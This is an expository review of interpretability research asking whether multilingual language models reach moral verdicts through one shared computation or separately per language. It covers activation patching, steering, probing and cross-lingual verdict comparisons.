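# Does a language model judge a moral case once, or once per language? Evidence from causal interventions

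## What it would mean to judge once or once per language

A large language model trained on text in many languages can answer the same moral question in English, Chinese or Hindi. The answers alone are not enough to tell whether one internal process produces them all or each language has its own. The difference matters to anyone who tests or corrects a model's moral behaviour in English and hopes that the result holds in other languages. The most direct way to find out is to change the model's internal states while it runs and observe the effect on its answer.

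Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) describe such a case in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. Wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and he has dated her for six months. A model condemns the parents when it is given the story in English, but takes their side when it is given a standard Chinese translation.

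The two verdicts could come from a single process applied to two different texts, rather than from separate English and Chinese moralities. Li and colleagues asked for translations in natural, colloquial Chinese, and elsewhere in their collection "frenemy" became "plastic sister" and YouTube clips became videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform. If a case is close to the line between acceptable and wrong, a small difference in what the words suggest can change the verdict even when the standard stays the same.

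Agreement between languages does not prove that a model judges only once, either. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small, which was trained on English, unfinished sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to". They gave Chinese equivalents to a model trained on Chinese. The English model preferred the right name in 99.5% of cases and the Chinese model in 84.5%. The two networks share no components, so their agreement cannot come from a shared computation. A model's written reasons also do not show whether it judged once. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that verdicts diverged across six languages while the written reasoning stayed much more alike.

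Besides comparing answers, Li and colleagues varied the language of the story and the language of the written reasoning separately, and found that both affect the verdict. They warn that their instruction controls only what the model writes and gives no access to the computation behind it. Another complication is that a model that has just written a rationale in Chinese bases its verdict on text that includes that rationale. Li and colleagues also mention a parallel with bilingual people, who tend to judge more leniently in a language that is not their own. A psychologist cannot copy the state of someone's brain halfway through the English session into the Chinese session, but an experimenter can do something quite close to that with a language model.

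### From a prompt to a verdict

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. Researchers also call these hidden states the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the list it received. Gemma-3-4b, a small model from Google, has 34 layers, so a 200-token story produces 6,800 hidden states, each a list of 2,560 numbers.

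Attention heads and feed-forward networks both add to a token's hidden state. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward networks process each token separately. When the prompt ends, for example with "Answer:", the model uses the last token's hidden state to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. Information from earlier in the prompt can therefore influence the verdict about the parents and the girlfriend only if attention heads bring it to the last position.

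In experiments, the verdict is measured as the score of one answer minus the score of the other, such as "wrong" minus "acceptable" or A minus B. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this difference more than other measures because it detects partial shifts that don't change which answer scores higher. However, a change that merely damages the model brings the two scores closer together, which can be mistaken for a shift in the verdict.

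### Reading a state and changing it

The least invasive way to look inside a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), probes identified the direction of cause and effect from models' hidden states with at least 0.94 accuracy, yet the same models could be confidently wrong when answering yes-or-no questions about the same material.

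Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its internal states. The experimenter saves a hidden state, or the output of one component, from a donor run, writes it over the corresponding state in a recipient run, and lets that run continue. (Many papers call the two runs "source" and "target".) *PatchLens* (2026), an explanation for non-specialists, uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the donor prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the recipient. If the recipient run then answers "Paris", the copied state contained enough information about the difference between the two prompts to change the answer.

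What we learn from an intervention depends on which prompts we pair. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that pairing an English sentence about the Colosseum with an Italian one changes the language but keeps the landmark, while pairing it with an English sentence about the Louvre changes the landmark but keeps the language. The moral equivalent of changing the landmark is a minimal pair, which is two versions of a story that differ in a few words and call for opposite verdicts. For example, the parents demand the test in one version and help without conditions in the other.

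Almost any state copied from another run will disturb a run somewhat, so an experiment across languages needs both a matched donor, taken from the same item in the other language, and a shuffled donor, taken from a different item. A single-language patching experiment in *Causal Tongue-Tie* shows how much this control can matter. It used 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered wrongly. Overwriting the last token's state with one from a question that nearly always had the same causal structure produced the right answer on 57.1% of them. A state from a random question did so on 31.0%, so more than half of the apparent success did not require a relevant donor.

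In steering, the experimenter computes a direction, usually the average hidden state over one group of inputs minus the average over another, and adds it to the model's hidden state during a run. Patching overwrites the state instead. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) compares the two methods on translation. If an averaged direction works as well as a state copied from the same sentence, the effect cannot depend on that sentence's content.

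In an ablation, the experimenter sets a component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs, or removes a direction from the hidden states, and checks whether the behaviour persists. This tests whether the model needs that part. Copying a state in tests whether that state is enough to produce the behaviour, and neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when another head fails. They cite one study in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution, so a head the model normally relies on may look nearly dispensable when ablated.

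All these operations can also act on sparse features. A sparse feature is one entry in a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from that dictionary. The approximation always leaves a remainder, which operations on features cannot act on.

### Four accounts of a verdict in two languages

The simplest account, *shared judgment*, is that one internal computation produces the verdict in every language. This fits the cases where the languages agree. The paternity case is harder for it to explain, because the same computation on the same material should return the same verdict unless the case is a near tie.

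If a model makes *separate judgments*, it uses different computations to produce the verdict in different languages. English text would activate one group of components and Chinese text another, and the two groups may have learned different norms from different training texts.

Two other accounts keep a common core but place the disagreement between languages before or after it. In the first, *language-dependent readings*, a single evaluator receives a different representation of the case from each language. The Chinese words for parents and family might, for example, produce a state in the early layers that gives more weight to family obligation. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar explanation for factual questions, where models contradict themselves across languages because they fail to map names into a common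 space. When they included the English name of the subject in prompts in other languages, both accuracy and consistency rose substantially. We would expect this result if the languages shared the same stored knowledge but the model sometimes failed to reach it from a name in another language.

With *altered expression*, the model reaches one judgment but changes it while putting it into words. The precedent again comes from factual questions. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) shows a model whose middle layers hold the correct answer, Ottawa, but whose Chinese output is "Toronto". This may not carry over to moral judgments, because a city's name has to be translated into Chinese, which can introduce an error, while a verdict given as the letter A or B hardly needs translating. Altered expression would then have to work through something cruder, such as a late preference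 for one of the two answers that differs between languages.

Two experiments would help distinguish the accounts. The first takes a hidden state from a middle layer of an English run and substitutes it for its counterpart in a Chinese run. The second disables a part of the model that is known to affect the verdict in English, then runs the model in Chinese. The first experiment needs both stories on which the two languages disagree and stories on which they agree. The hidden state comes from the English version of the same story when they disagree, and from the opposite member of an English minimal pair when they agree.

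| Account | Languages disagree; matched English state copied in | Languages agree; English state with the opposite verdict copied in | Part found in English disabled in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared judgment | Little change; such stories should be near ties | Chinese answer follows the donor | Chinese verdict weakens, as the English one does |
| Separate judgments | No more effect than a shuffled donor | No more effect than a shuffled donor | Chinese verdict survives |
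| Language-dependent readings | Chinese answer moves to the English verdict | Chinese answer follows the donor | Chinese verdict weakens |
| Altered expression | Chinese answer stays, because the late layers alter the judgment again | Chinese answer follows the donor | Chinese verdict weakens |

These predictions hold only if the experimenter keeps the output language fixed, because the copied state carries more than a verdict. Qian and Scherrer found that the last token's state in the middle layers also holds a signal to write English, and that copying it can turn the output into English. If this happens in the Chinese run, the alteration in Chinese never takes place, so altered expression gives the same result as language-dependent readings.

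The layer at which a state is copied also matters. A state from layer 20 reflects everything layers 1 to 19 computed in the donor run. If the English verdict is complete by then, the copy may transfer it however it was computed, because two separate computations can leave their results in the same form for the late layers to use. A successful copy therefore shows that the two languages share the processing after the patch. Testing whether they also share the earlier processing requires copies at earlier layers, or ablation. Copying too early fails because the attention heads above the patch still draw information from the Chinese story, and the last token may not yet hold anything worth transferring.

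Ablation can also mislead, because some heads matter for nearly everything. Disabling one of those would spoil verdicts in every language, but that result would not be evidence about moral judgment. Zhang and colleagues compared which heads were active across tasks in a single multilingual model. The correlation was 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of their naming task, and still 0.48 between the naming task and an unrelated English task. A fair test therefore has to show that the disabled part matters more for moral verdicts than for other questions of the same form.

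Nobody appears to have published the copying experiment for a moral verdict. The nearest evidence comes from studies of word meanings, facts and grammar, and from experiments that intervene on values but do not copy a verdict from one language to another.

### Once, and to what degree

A model processes the English and Chinese versions of a moral case in separate runs, and nothing carries over between them. Judging the case "once" can therefore only mean that the same parts of the model do the same work in both runs, which is a stronger condition than doing similar work. The two single-language models that Zhang and colleagues studied went through nearly the same steps. Both detected the repeated name, suppressed attention to it and copied the other name, but each used its own attention heads. One multilingual model could in principle contain two such copies of a moral procedure. The copies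 might agree on almost every story, but correcting the English copy would not change the Chinese one.

On all four accounts, the early layers have to make sense of Chinese characters and the late layers have to choose Chinese words, so the sharing cannot extend from the first layer to the last. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that models process input in a language-specific space, solve the task in English-centred middle layers, and return to a language-specific space for the output. Qian and Scherrer report a related sequence in Gemma-3-4b. A default signal for English appears at the last token around layers 15 and 16, the content of the sentence becomes transferable at layer 17, and the model settles on a specific non-English output language at about layer 24. Two other models showed the same order at different depths. The question about moral verdicts concerns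 the middle layers, and it assumes that moral evaluation happens there, which is unproven. Even if the middle layers are shared, they may lean towards English, in which case a single judgment could well be an English judgment applied in every other language.

Within that stretch, languages share components to different degrees. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. They copied the output of one attention head at a time between prompts that differed in the pronoun, mapped the important heads for each language, and correlated the maps. Languages that inflect their verbs had similar maps. The maps for languages that don't were less similar to these, though English came closer to the inflecting group in the third person singular, where it adds an ending. Zhang and colleagues found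 something comparable with the past tense. English and Chinese used largely the same heads, but English also used additional feed-forward networks to mark the verb.

If moral judgment works at all like this, the answer may vary with the kind of case. A model could use the same parts in every language to judge theft, but add language-specific parts to judge a quarrel over what a son's parents owe his girlfriend. The answer would also depend on the measure. Gidi and colleagues found more sharing when they measured the contrast between two verb forms than when they measured the score of the correct form alone. An experimenter who measures verdicts has to make the same choice.

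## What answers and readable internal states show without intervention

### Different verdicts, similar reasons

Most research on language models' moral judgment in several languages compares the models' answers. In one of the broadest comparisons, Farid and colleagues put moral questions to 13 open-weight models (2 to 70 billion parameters) in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated two question sets from English and one from Chinese. A fourth set, UniMoral, has 194 dilemmas in each language, with verdicts from speakers of that language.

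On questions of English origin, the models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish verdicts 18% of the time, from their Russian verdicts 20% of the time, and from their Chinese verdicts 21% of the time. On questions of Chinese origin, English and Chinese verdicts differed 18% of the time, the lowest rate for any pair of languages, so these questions did not reveal a separate Chinese pattern.

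Part of this disagreement probably comes from how well the models handle each language. Farid and colleagues scored the UniMoral answers with weighted F1, which measures agreement with the human verdicts from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.75 for English, 0.62 for Chinese, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi. If the human verdicts divide evenly between two options, a model that always picks the same option scores 0.33. The Hindi score is no better than that, so it looks more like trouble with the task than a distinct moral outlook.

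The written reasons varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model score how strongly each of Qwen-3.5-27B's explanations drew on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for overall well-being, received the most weight in five languages, with 38% to 56% of the total. In Hindi, duty-based ethics received the most, with 38%. An expert independently scored 40 of the explanations and came close to the second model's scores.

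This similarity is weaker evidence for a shared judgment than it may seem. It comes from one model, while the disagreement rates pool all 13. Many of the prompts also name an ethical theory. The Hindi prompt for one question set describes the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and other prompts ask for a judgment based on duties or virtues. The prompts give the same set of instructions in every language, so the instructions alone could produce much the same mix of frameworks in each. But they can't be the only influence, because the Hindi prompts gave the same instructions and produced a different mix.

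Farid and colleagues also searched the public training data of another model, OLMo-2-32B, for passages that matched its answers word for word. Only about 3% of the text of its English answers matched anything, and the rates in other languages were similarly low. For Chinese answers, 89% of the matching web documents were in Chinese. This does little to show that the model learned its Chinese morality from Chinese texts, as the account of separate judgments suggests, because a search for identical phrases can hardly match a Chinese answer to an English page. The result would look the same if the model had learned most of its moral standards in English and used Chinese texts only to learn how to word them.

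### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

Li and colleagues used 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Nine models judged the stories in four conditions, which paired an English or Chinese story with English or Chinese reasoning. The experimenters set the reasoning language by telling the model that it was a native speaker who thinks only in that language.

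For each condition, Li and colleagues recorded the share of cases in which a model ruled against the narrator. On the Reddit posts, switching the reasoning language changed this share by 7.2 percentage points on average, and switching the story language changed it by 3.5. The shifts were almost the same on the Chinese stories, at 6.9 and 3.3 points. Reasoning in Chinese tended to make the models more lenient. When Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment on eight models, using Google Translate instead of a language model to translate, the shifts were 7.8 and 3.4 points.

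These figures record net change, so they don't show that the reasoning language matters twice as much. If a Chinese translation turns 50 verdicts against the narrator and 50 others in the narrator's favour, the share of verdicts against the narrator stays the same, although 100 verdicts have changed. Li and colleagues also counted the individual verdicts that flipped, and by that count the reasoning language had no larger effect than the story language. Averaged over the nine models, switching the story language flipped 18.3% of verdicts on the Reddit posts and switching the reasoning language flipped 17.8%. On the Chinese stories, the story language flipped 16.1% and the reasoning language 13.1%.

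Reasoning in Chinese makes models somewhat more lenient overall, while a Chinese story makes about as many verdicts harsher as it makes more lenient. A model can become more lenient overall without understanding any particular case differently. We would expect changes in both directions if the model's reading of a story depended on the language, but a shared judgment could also produce them if many of the cases are borderline. Distinguishing these two explanations would require knowing how many verdicts flip when an English paraphrase replaces the original English story.

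Li and colleagues found some evidence that models keep the same moral standard across languages. They had language models rate each story for moral considerations such as harm, equality and loyalty, then estimated how much weight each consideration had in a model's verdicts. The ranking of the weights barely changed between language conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The baseline tendency to condemn varied more, especially when the reasoning language changed. Li and colleagues conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese.

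Some of Li and colleagues' examples fit this poorly. In one, a couple who have lost their apartment because of their child's medical debts move in with the wife's sister, and the hosts object when the couple shower together. When the story and reasoning are in English, the model faults the hosts for placing a needless restriction on guests under extreme stress. When both are in Chinese, it says that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can cause awkwardness in Chinese families. Li and colleagues chose this case because the verdict flipped, so it is weak evidence of how common such reasoning is. But weights estimated over hundreds of stories could stay stable even if the model applied a different norm in a minority of them.

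There are several possible reasons for the leniency of Chinese reasoning:

- The Chinese rationales were about four times shorter, and lenient verdicts went with shorter rationales in general, so the models may simply have deliberated less.
- Some models often ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Ernie, a model from Baidu, followed it on 37% of the Reddit posts and on none of the Chinese stories, and it also had the largest shift. Among the six models that complied more than 90% of the time, the two effects were 5.2 and 3.5 points.
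- The instruction may have made the model play a Chinese person. Asking for answers in Chinese that apply English moral standards reduced the effect but did not remove it.

With the story language fixed, 19.3% of verdicts differed between English and Chinese reasoning, but only 2.9% differed among the quarter of cases where the two rationales were most alike. The verdict may follow from the written rationale, or clear cases may produce both similar rationales and stable verdicts without either causing the other. Li and colleagues call their evidence a statistical association, which is consistent with both explanations.

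### Stories that leave something open

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, proposes that the disagreement comes from speakers' experience with institutions. People who live with corrupt or unreliable institutions may judge bribery or tax evasion less harshly, and their languages may carry traces of this into a model's training data. He tested this on six leading models in nine languages, from Danish, whose speakers live with little corruption, to Bengali, whose speakers live with a great deal. He preregistered both studies, fixing his predictions before seeing the data.

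In the first study, the prompts stated the institutional problem explicitly, for example by asking whether it is acceptable to make an informal payment to an official for a permit. Across 48,128 ratings, answers differed between languages no more on these questions than on private disputes between people.

The second study added ambiguous stories, which hint at an institutional problem without naming it. Powdthavee averaged each story's acceptability ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, within each of the nine languages and measured divergence as the standard deviation of those averages. Ratings diverged more for the 15 ambiguous stories than for nine control stories about private matters (p = 0.007), but not clearly more for the 15 explicit stories than for the controls (p = 0.142).

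There is solid support for the claim that divergence grows when the cues are ambiguous, but not for the claim that it shrinks when they are explicit. The main preregistered test compared ambiguous and explicit stories directly, and the result was not significant (p = 0.086). The differences are also small. The standard deviations for the ambiguous stories ranged from 0.04 to 0.34 of a point, and the two lowest were for stories about favouring relatives over merit. The divergence between languages did not clearly follow the differences between their institutions (a correlation of 0.16, p = 0.21). Powdthavee reports that the expected pattern appears in eight of the nine languages, with Chinese as the exception, but this comes from an exploratory analysis he ran after seeing the data.

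If the difference between ambiguous and explicit stories is real, at least two explanations fit the models' answers. Powdthavee suggests that safety training has taught models a uniform response to words like "bribe", which hides differences between languages unless such words are absent. Alternatively, an ambiguous story may leave the model to guess a fact, such as whether a fee is legitimate, and the guess may vary with the language. Stating the fact would then remove the disagreement even if the model applied the same moral standard in every language.

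### Moral categories that a probe can read in both languages

In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1 for moral categories that English and Chinese share. They started from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each has a virtue and a vice, which gives ten categories. A language model wrote pairs of sentence endings for these categories. After "At the animal shelter," for example, the narrator either shows compassion by volunteering or shows apathy by ignoring the animals.

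Hu and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of each sentence. A probe choosing among all ten categories was most accurate in the middle layers, at about 66% in English and 63% in Chinese, compared with 10% for guessing. To compare the languages, they trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each category in each language. For example, they trained an English probe for the virtue of care to distinguish English sentences in that category from those in the other nine. They then tested each English probe on Chinese sentences and each Chinese probe on English ones.

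They summarise the outcome for each category as a transfer discrepancy:

δ = accuracy(English probe on Chinese) − accuracy(Chinese probe on English)

For care, δ was about −0.28, meaning the Chinese probe did about 28 percentage points better on English sentences than the English probe did on Chinese ones. Betrayal, the vice opposed to loyalty, gave a similar δ of −0.29. The English probe transferred better for the virtues of sanctity (+0.30) and authority (+0.22).

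The formula measures only how lopsided the transfer is, so δ is zero whether both probes reach 90% on the other language or both reach 55%. Hu and colleagues therefore also look at the accuracies when δ is near zero. They report strong transfer in both directions for the vice of sanctity, which covers degradation and defilement. Transfer was poor in both directions for cheating, loyalty as a virtue and defiance of authority. Taken at face value, these results show that the moral categories are partly shared between the languages, to an extent that varies a good deal by category.

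Hu and colleagues attribute the asymmetries to culture. They suggest that the Chinese representation of care includes the Confucian idea of *ren*, or benevolence, which is broader than the Western concern with avoiding harm, so a Chinese probe covers the English cases but not vice versa. They attribute the result for sanctity to the wide range of religious and theoretical texts in the English training data. They did not test either explanation, and the way they built the sentences could explain the asymmetries more simply.

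The sentences came from two dictionaries of moral words, one English and one Chinese. The instructions required each listed word to appear in the ending that matched its category. The opposite ending did not need a listed word, but in the published examples it contains an obvious antonym such as "apathy" or "indifference". Attention heads can carry the meaning of such a word to the last token. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting a mention of something like compassion, and it could transfer to Chinese because the model represents the English and Chinese words for compassion similarly. That would show that the two languages share a moral vocabulary in the model, but it would not establish that they share an evaluation of conduct.

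The dictionaries could also produce the asymmetries. The Chinese one is not a translation of the English one; its compilers set out to capture concepts particular to Chinese culture. Its care category includes a word for politely asking after someone's health, and its loyalty category includes a phrase for an official who refuses bribes, which most Western readers would classify as fairness. An English loyalty probe that doesn't classify this phrase as loyalty is correct by the English definition. In such cases, δ reflects how two groups of scholars sorted their words and need not reflect anything about Llama-3.1.

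The amount of training data also differed, with 11,014 Chinese sentences and 4,208 English ones. This could explain why Chinese probes transferred better for care and betrayal, but not why English probes did better on sanctity. A probe also has a cutoff as well as a direction. If the model places all Chinese sentences slightly to one side of the English ones, an English probe can misclassify many Chinese sentences even when its direction separates virtue from vice well.

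A better test would train both probes on equal numbers of translated sentences that convey a wrong through what happens, without naming it, such as "He read her diary while she slept," which contains no word from either dictionary. Even then, the probes would detect only the topic and moral tone of a sentence. Hu and colleagues did not ask the model for a verdict in the transfer test. In a separate experiment, they used directions from the same sentences to steer what the model wrote.

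### Inconsistent answers and dissimilar states

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, connect hidden states to disagreement between answers, though on questions of reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense. They tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. They mainly used the logit lens, which applies a model's final scoring step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which words already score highly there. For a question in Hindi, they compared the middle layers' scores for the answer choices in Hindi with those for the same choices in English.

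The smaller models mostly favoured the English wording in their middle layers. The larger ones moved towards the language of the question, and in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma the native wording overtook the English from layer 22 onwards. A plot of hidden states for 50 parallel questions showed a similar pattern. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the languages largely overlapped between layers 18 and 38, although low-resource languages such as Yoruba stayed separate. In the larger Gemma, the languages overlapped only partly between layers 14 and 26, then separated into clusters.

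Languages that stayed further from English also tended to give less consistent answers. For Qwen 2.5 on the commonsense questions, the correlation between distance from English and consistency was −0.9 at all three sizes. On the reading questions it was only −0.4 in the smallest Qwen and zero in the largest. Lim and colleagues suggest that large models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language, so leaving the common space reduces their consistency less. The correlations may also arise because a language with little training data can be far from English and produce poor answers, without the distance causing the errors.

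To test for a causal link, Lim and colleagues added a direction that pushes the hidden state towards English. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, this made answers more accurate and more consistent with the English ones, and pushing the other way made them worse. Steering had much less effect in the larger models. The success in small models fits the idea that they have shared machinery that prompts in some languages fail to activate. But knowledge questions have right answers, and models usually get closer to them in English. If the same push made a moral verdict given in Chinese agree with the English one, it might only have replaced one standard with another. Lim and colleagues warn that English-centred methods could reinforce cultural bias outside reasoning tasks.

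The trend with size is a reason not to generalise about moral verdicts from small models. If larger models do more of their processing in language-specific states, a model with 4 billion parameters could use the same moral computation across languages, while a model ten times its size performs it separately for each language.

### From similar states to a shared judgment

Even if someone repeated the probe experiment with all the controls it needs, and a probe for harm transferred perfectly between English and Chinese, the model could still judge a case separately in each language. The later layers might use the harm signal to reach the verdict in English, but use a signal for family obligation instead in Chinese. The verdicts would still mostly agree, because most stories that involve serious harm also involve a broken obligation.

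Two runs can also use the same signal in different ways. For example, the English and Chinese states might both encode how much harm an act does, but an attention head active only in Chinese might reduce that signal's effect when a parent is responsible. The states before that head would be nearly identical, so comparing them would not show that the model later uses them differently.

Dissimilar states do not prove separate judgments either. An attention head may respond to only a few directions in a hidden state. English and Chinese states could give that head the same information while differing in almost every other respect, including the output language they make more likely. A plot of the states would then show two separate clusters, even though a single component produced both verdicts.

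## Patching word meanings between languages

Copying a model's hidden states from one language to another can show whether differences between those states affect the answer. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, using simple nouns for things one can draw. They wanted to know whether a model represents a book the same way when it reads "Buch" in German and "livre" in French.

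### The language arrives before the noun

Dumas and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each of their prompts shows five words with their translations and stops partway through a sixth pair, as in `Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "`. The model's next token should begin the Italian word. To score an answer, they summed the probabilities of the first tokens of all suitable words in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all counted as French for a shop.

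In the first experiment, every donor run translated a noun from German into Italian, and every recipient run translated a different noun from French into Chinese. Suppose the donor's noun is "book" and the recipient's is "lemon". The experimenters took the donor's hidden state at the last token, which is the opening quotation mark, and wrote it over the recipient's state at the same point:

h(recipient, last token, layer j) ← h(donor, last token, layer j)

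They did this one layer at a time, with 200 pairs of prompts, and recorded the probabilities of four answers, the Italian and Chinese words for "book" and "lemon".

| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | Lemon in Chinese (柠檬) |
| 12–16 | Lemon in Italian ("limone") |
| 17–31 | Book in Italian ("libro") |

Up to layer 11, the last token's state contains nothing specific to the translation, so replacing it doesn't affect the answer. Dumas and colleagues checked this with donor prompts that paired random words in random languages, which gave the model no task to infer. Copying states from those prompts also left the recipient's answers intact up to layer 11. From about layer 12, the copied state specifies Italian as the output language but not yet the noun. Attention heads in later layers then retrieve the concept of a lemon from the French word earlier in the recipient's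 prompt. From about layer 17, the copied state also contains the donor's noun.

The middle row shows that the language of the answer can change while the noun stays the same. That stage was less distinct in Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5, which suggests that those models compute the language and the noun closer to the same time. The order may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual questions that found the reverse.

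The Chinese word for "book" never became the likely answer. By the time the noun reaches the last token, the signal for Italian is already there, so the copy transfers both. This leaves two possibilities. The model may represent a book in general, separately from the choice of language, and need one procedure per language for turning meanings into words. Or it may represent a specifically German book and need a different procedure for each direction of translation, such as German nouns into Italian ones. For ten languages, that would take 90 procedures instead of ten.

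### One noun averaged over five languages

To distinguish these possibilities, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch from the end of the prompt to the noun. They replaced the recipient's state at the last token of the French word for lemon with the donor's state at the last token of "Buch", at layer j and every layer after it. Llama 2 gave the Chinese word for book when the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. Patches that began later did not have this effect because information about the noun had already reached the end of the prompt.

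A model with entangled meanings could also pass this test, by recognising a German book and applying its German-to-Chinese procedure. So the experimenters next used five donor prompts for the same noun, with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and a different output language in each. They patched in the average of the five states. If every state is the sum of a common meaning and a marker for the language, averaging keeps the meaning and blurs only the marker:

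average state = meaning of "book" + average of the five language markers

If the meanings are entangled, the average mixes five different codes, and no procedure specific to one pair of languages should be able to handle it properly.

The probability of the Chinese word for book stayed high and was higher than with a single donor. Averaging also improved results in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was built to be multilingual. Dumas and colleagues conclude that these models use representations of nouns that do not depend on the language, and compare the averaging to a majority vote.

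The averaged state also works for answers longer than one word. In a further test, the recipient prompt asked for a dictionary definition, and the experimenters replaced the state of the word to be defined with an average of states from other languages. The resulting definitions were about as close to BabelNet's as those the model wrote when it saw the word itself, or slightly closer. Results were similar whether the donor states came from translation prompts or definition prompts.

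### Would a partly shared code pass the same test?

Averaging can also help when languages share only part of their code for a noun. Suppose the state for "book" in each language contains a common part and an equally large part specific to that language, and that the language-specific parts point in unrelated directions. Averaging over five languages leaves the common part at full strength but shrinks the language-specific part by a factor of √5, to about 45%. The common part is then more than twice as strong as the rest, so later layers can read the noun more easily. The improvement is therefore good evidence that a common part exists and that the model can use it, but weak evidence that the states have no language-specific part.

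In a control experiment, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five sets of example words while keeping the language pair fixed, and the result did not improve. The gain must therefore come from combining languages rather than from smoothing out accidental effects of the examples. They explain it by a fully shared code that the model recovers more reliably from some languages than from others, but a partly shared code fits the evidence equally well.

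This result doesn't quite rule out even full entanglement. Vectors with thousands of entries can be added with little interference, so the average still contains a weak version of the German representation of "book", a weak version of the Dutch one, and so on. If each of these triggered its own procedure for translating into Chinese, the five weak effects would all favour the same word. But a Dutch-to-Chinese procedure would then have to act in a prompt whose examples are all French, which seems unlikely. A more direct test for private codes would subtract the average over the other languages from the German state and patch in only the remainder. If the remainder for "book" still made "book" more likely than the remainder for another noun did, German would have a usable code of its own.

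The answer was supposed to be in Chinese, and one of the five donors already contained the Chinese word, so that donor could account for part of the improvement. The definition test in English avoids this problem because none of its donor words were English.

### When the common code appears, and where patched translations mislead

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) removed this difficulty in *When Meanings Meet* by leaving English and both languages of the recipient prompt out of the average. They still had dozens of language pairs to use as donors, with 42 available when the recipient prompt translated from French into English. They also scored complete words, since "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token. Their 256 pairs of nouns had human translations and came from a larger and more varied vocabulary than the names of picturable objects. They tested 26 versions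 of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, saved at different points in its training.

For most language pairs, patching in the averaged noun produced the right word about as often as asking the model to translate that noun, or more often. This held throughout training, and Körner and colleagues conclude that the common code arises early. The first saved version had processed roughly 48 billion of an eventual 4 trillion tokens. The comparison is a weak test for the earliest versions, which translated poorly and often wrote gibberish. But there was no sign of a long period in which EuroLLM had good representations within one language that failed to transfer to others.

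The results also bear on whether the common code is English. For comparison, Körner and colleagues took donor states from prompts that only copied an English word. When the output was Chinese or Russian, these English states did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes did worse. They generally did better in OLMo-2 7B, whose training text was English with some other languages mixed in by accident. How English the common code is may therefore depend on the training data.

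Native speakers then reviewed the patched translations and found that some of the apparent improvement came from an easier task rather than better translation. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and the unpatched model might translate it as "avocado" where the dataset expected "attorney". Few other languages use one word for both, so the average contains only the lawyer meaning, and patching shifted the answer to "attorney". Similarly, the unpatched model copied the French "tour" into English unchanged, while the patched model wrote "tower". Patching helped less with rare nouns, and for the rarest French and Spanish words it caused more errors than it prevented.

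This side effect would be a serious problem with moral vocabulary. If a Chinese word for what children owe their parents covers more than its English counterpart, averaging over many languages will tend to lose the extra meaning. After patching, runs in different languages would then give the same answer because averaging had removed the source of their disagreement. Copying from one language at a time is safer for moral questions.

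### Meanings that transfer between separate models

Patching can work even between models that share no components. Two recent projects use Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language. The workshop paper *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* (2026) reports that hidden states copied directly from one language's model into another's shift the second model's predictions in ways that fit the meaning of the copied states, most strongly in the early and middle layers.

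In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used several thousand translated sentences to compute a rotation, which turns the whole space of one model's hidden states to match another's without stretching it. They then ran an English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is", took the states at the country's name, rotated them, and patched them into a German model reading the same kind of sentence about a different country. This made the donor country's capital more probable in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the donor states came from the German model itself. Across five recipient languages, the rotated English states succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with 76% to 98% for states from the same model. Random vectors with the same overall statistics succeeded about half the time, and English states copied without rotation did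 clearly worse than that.

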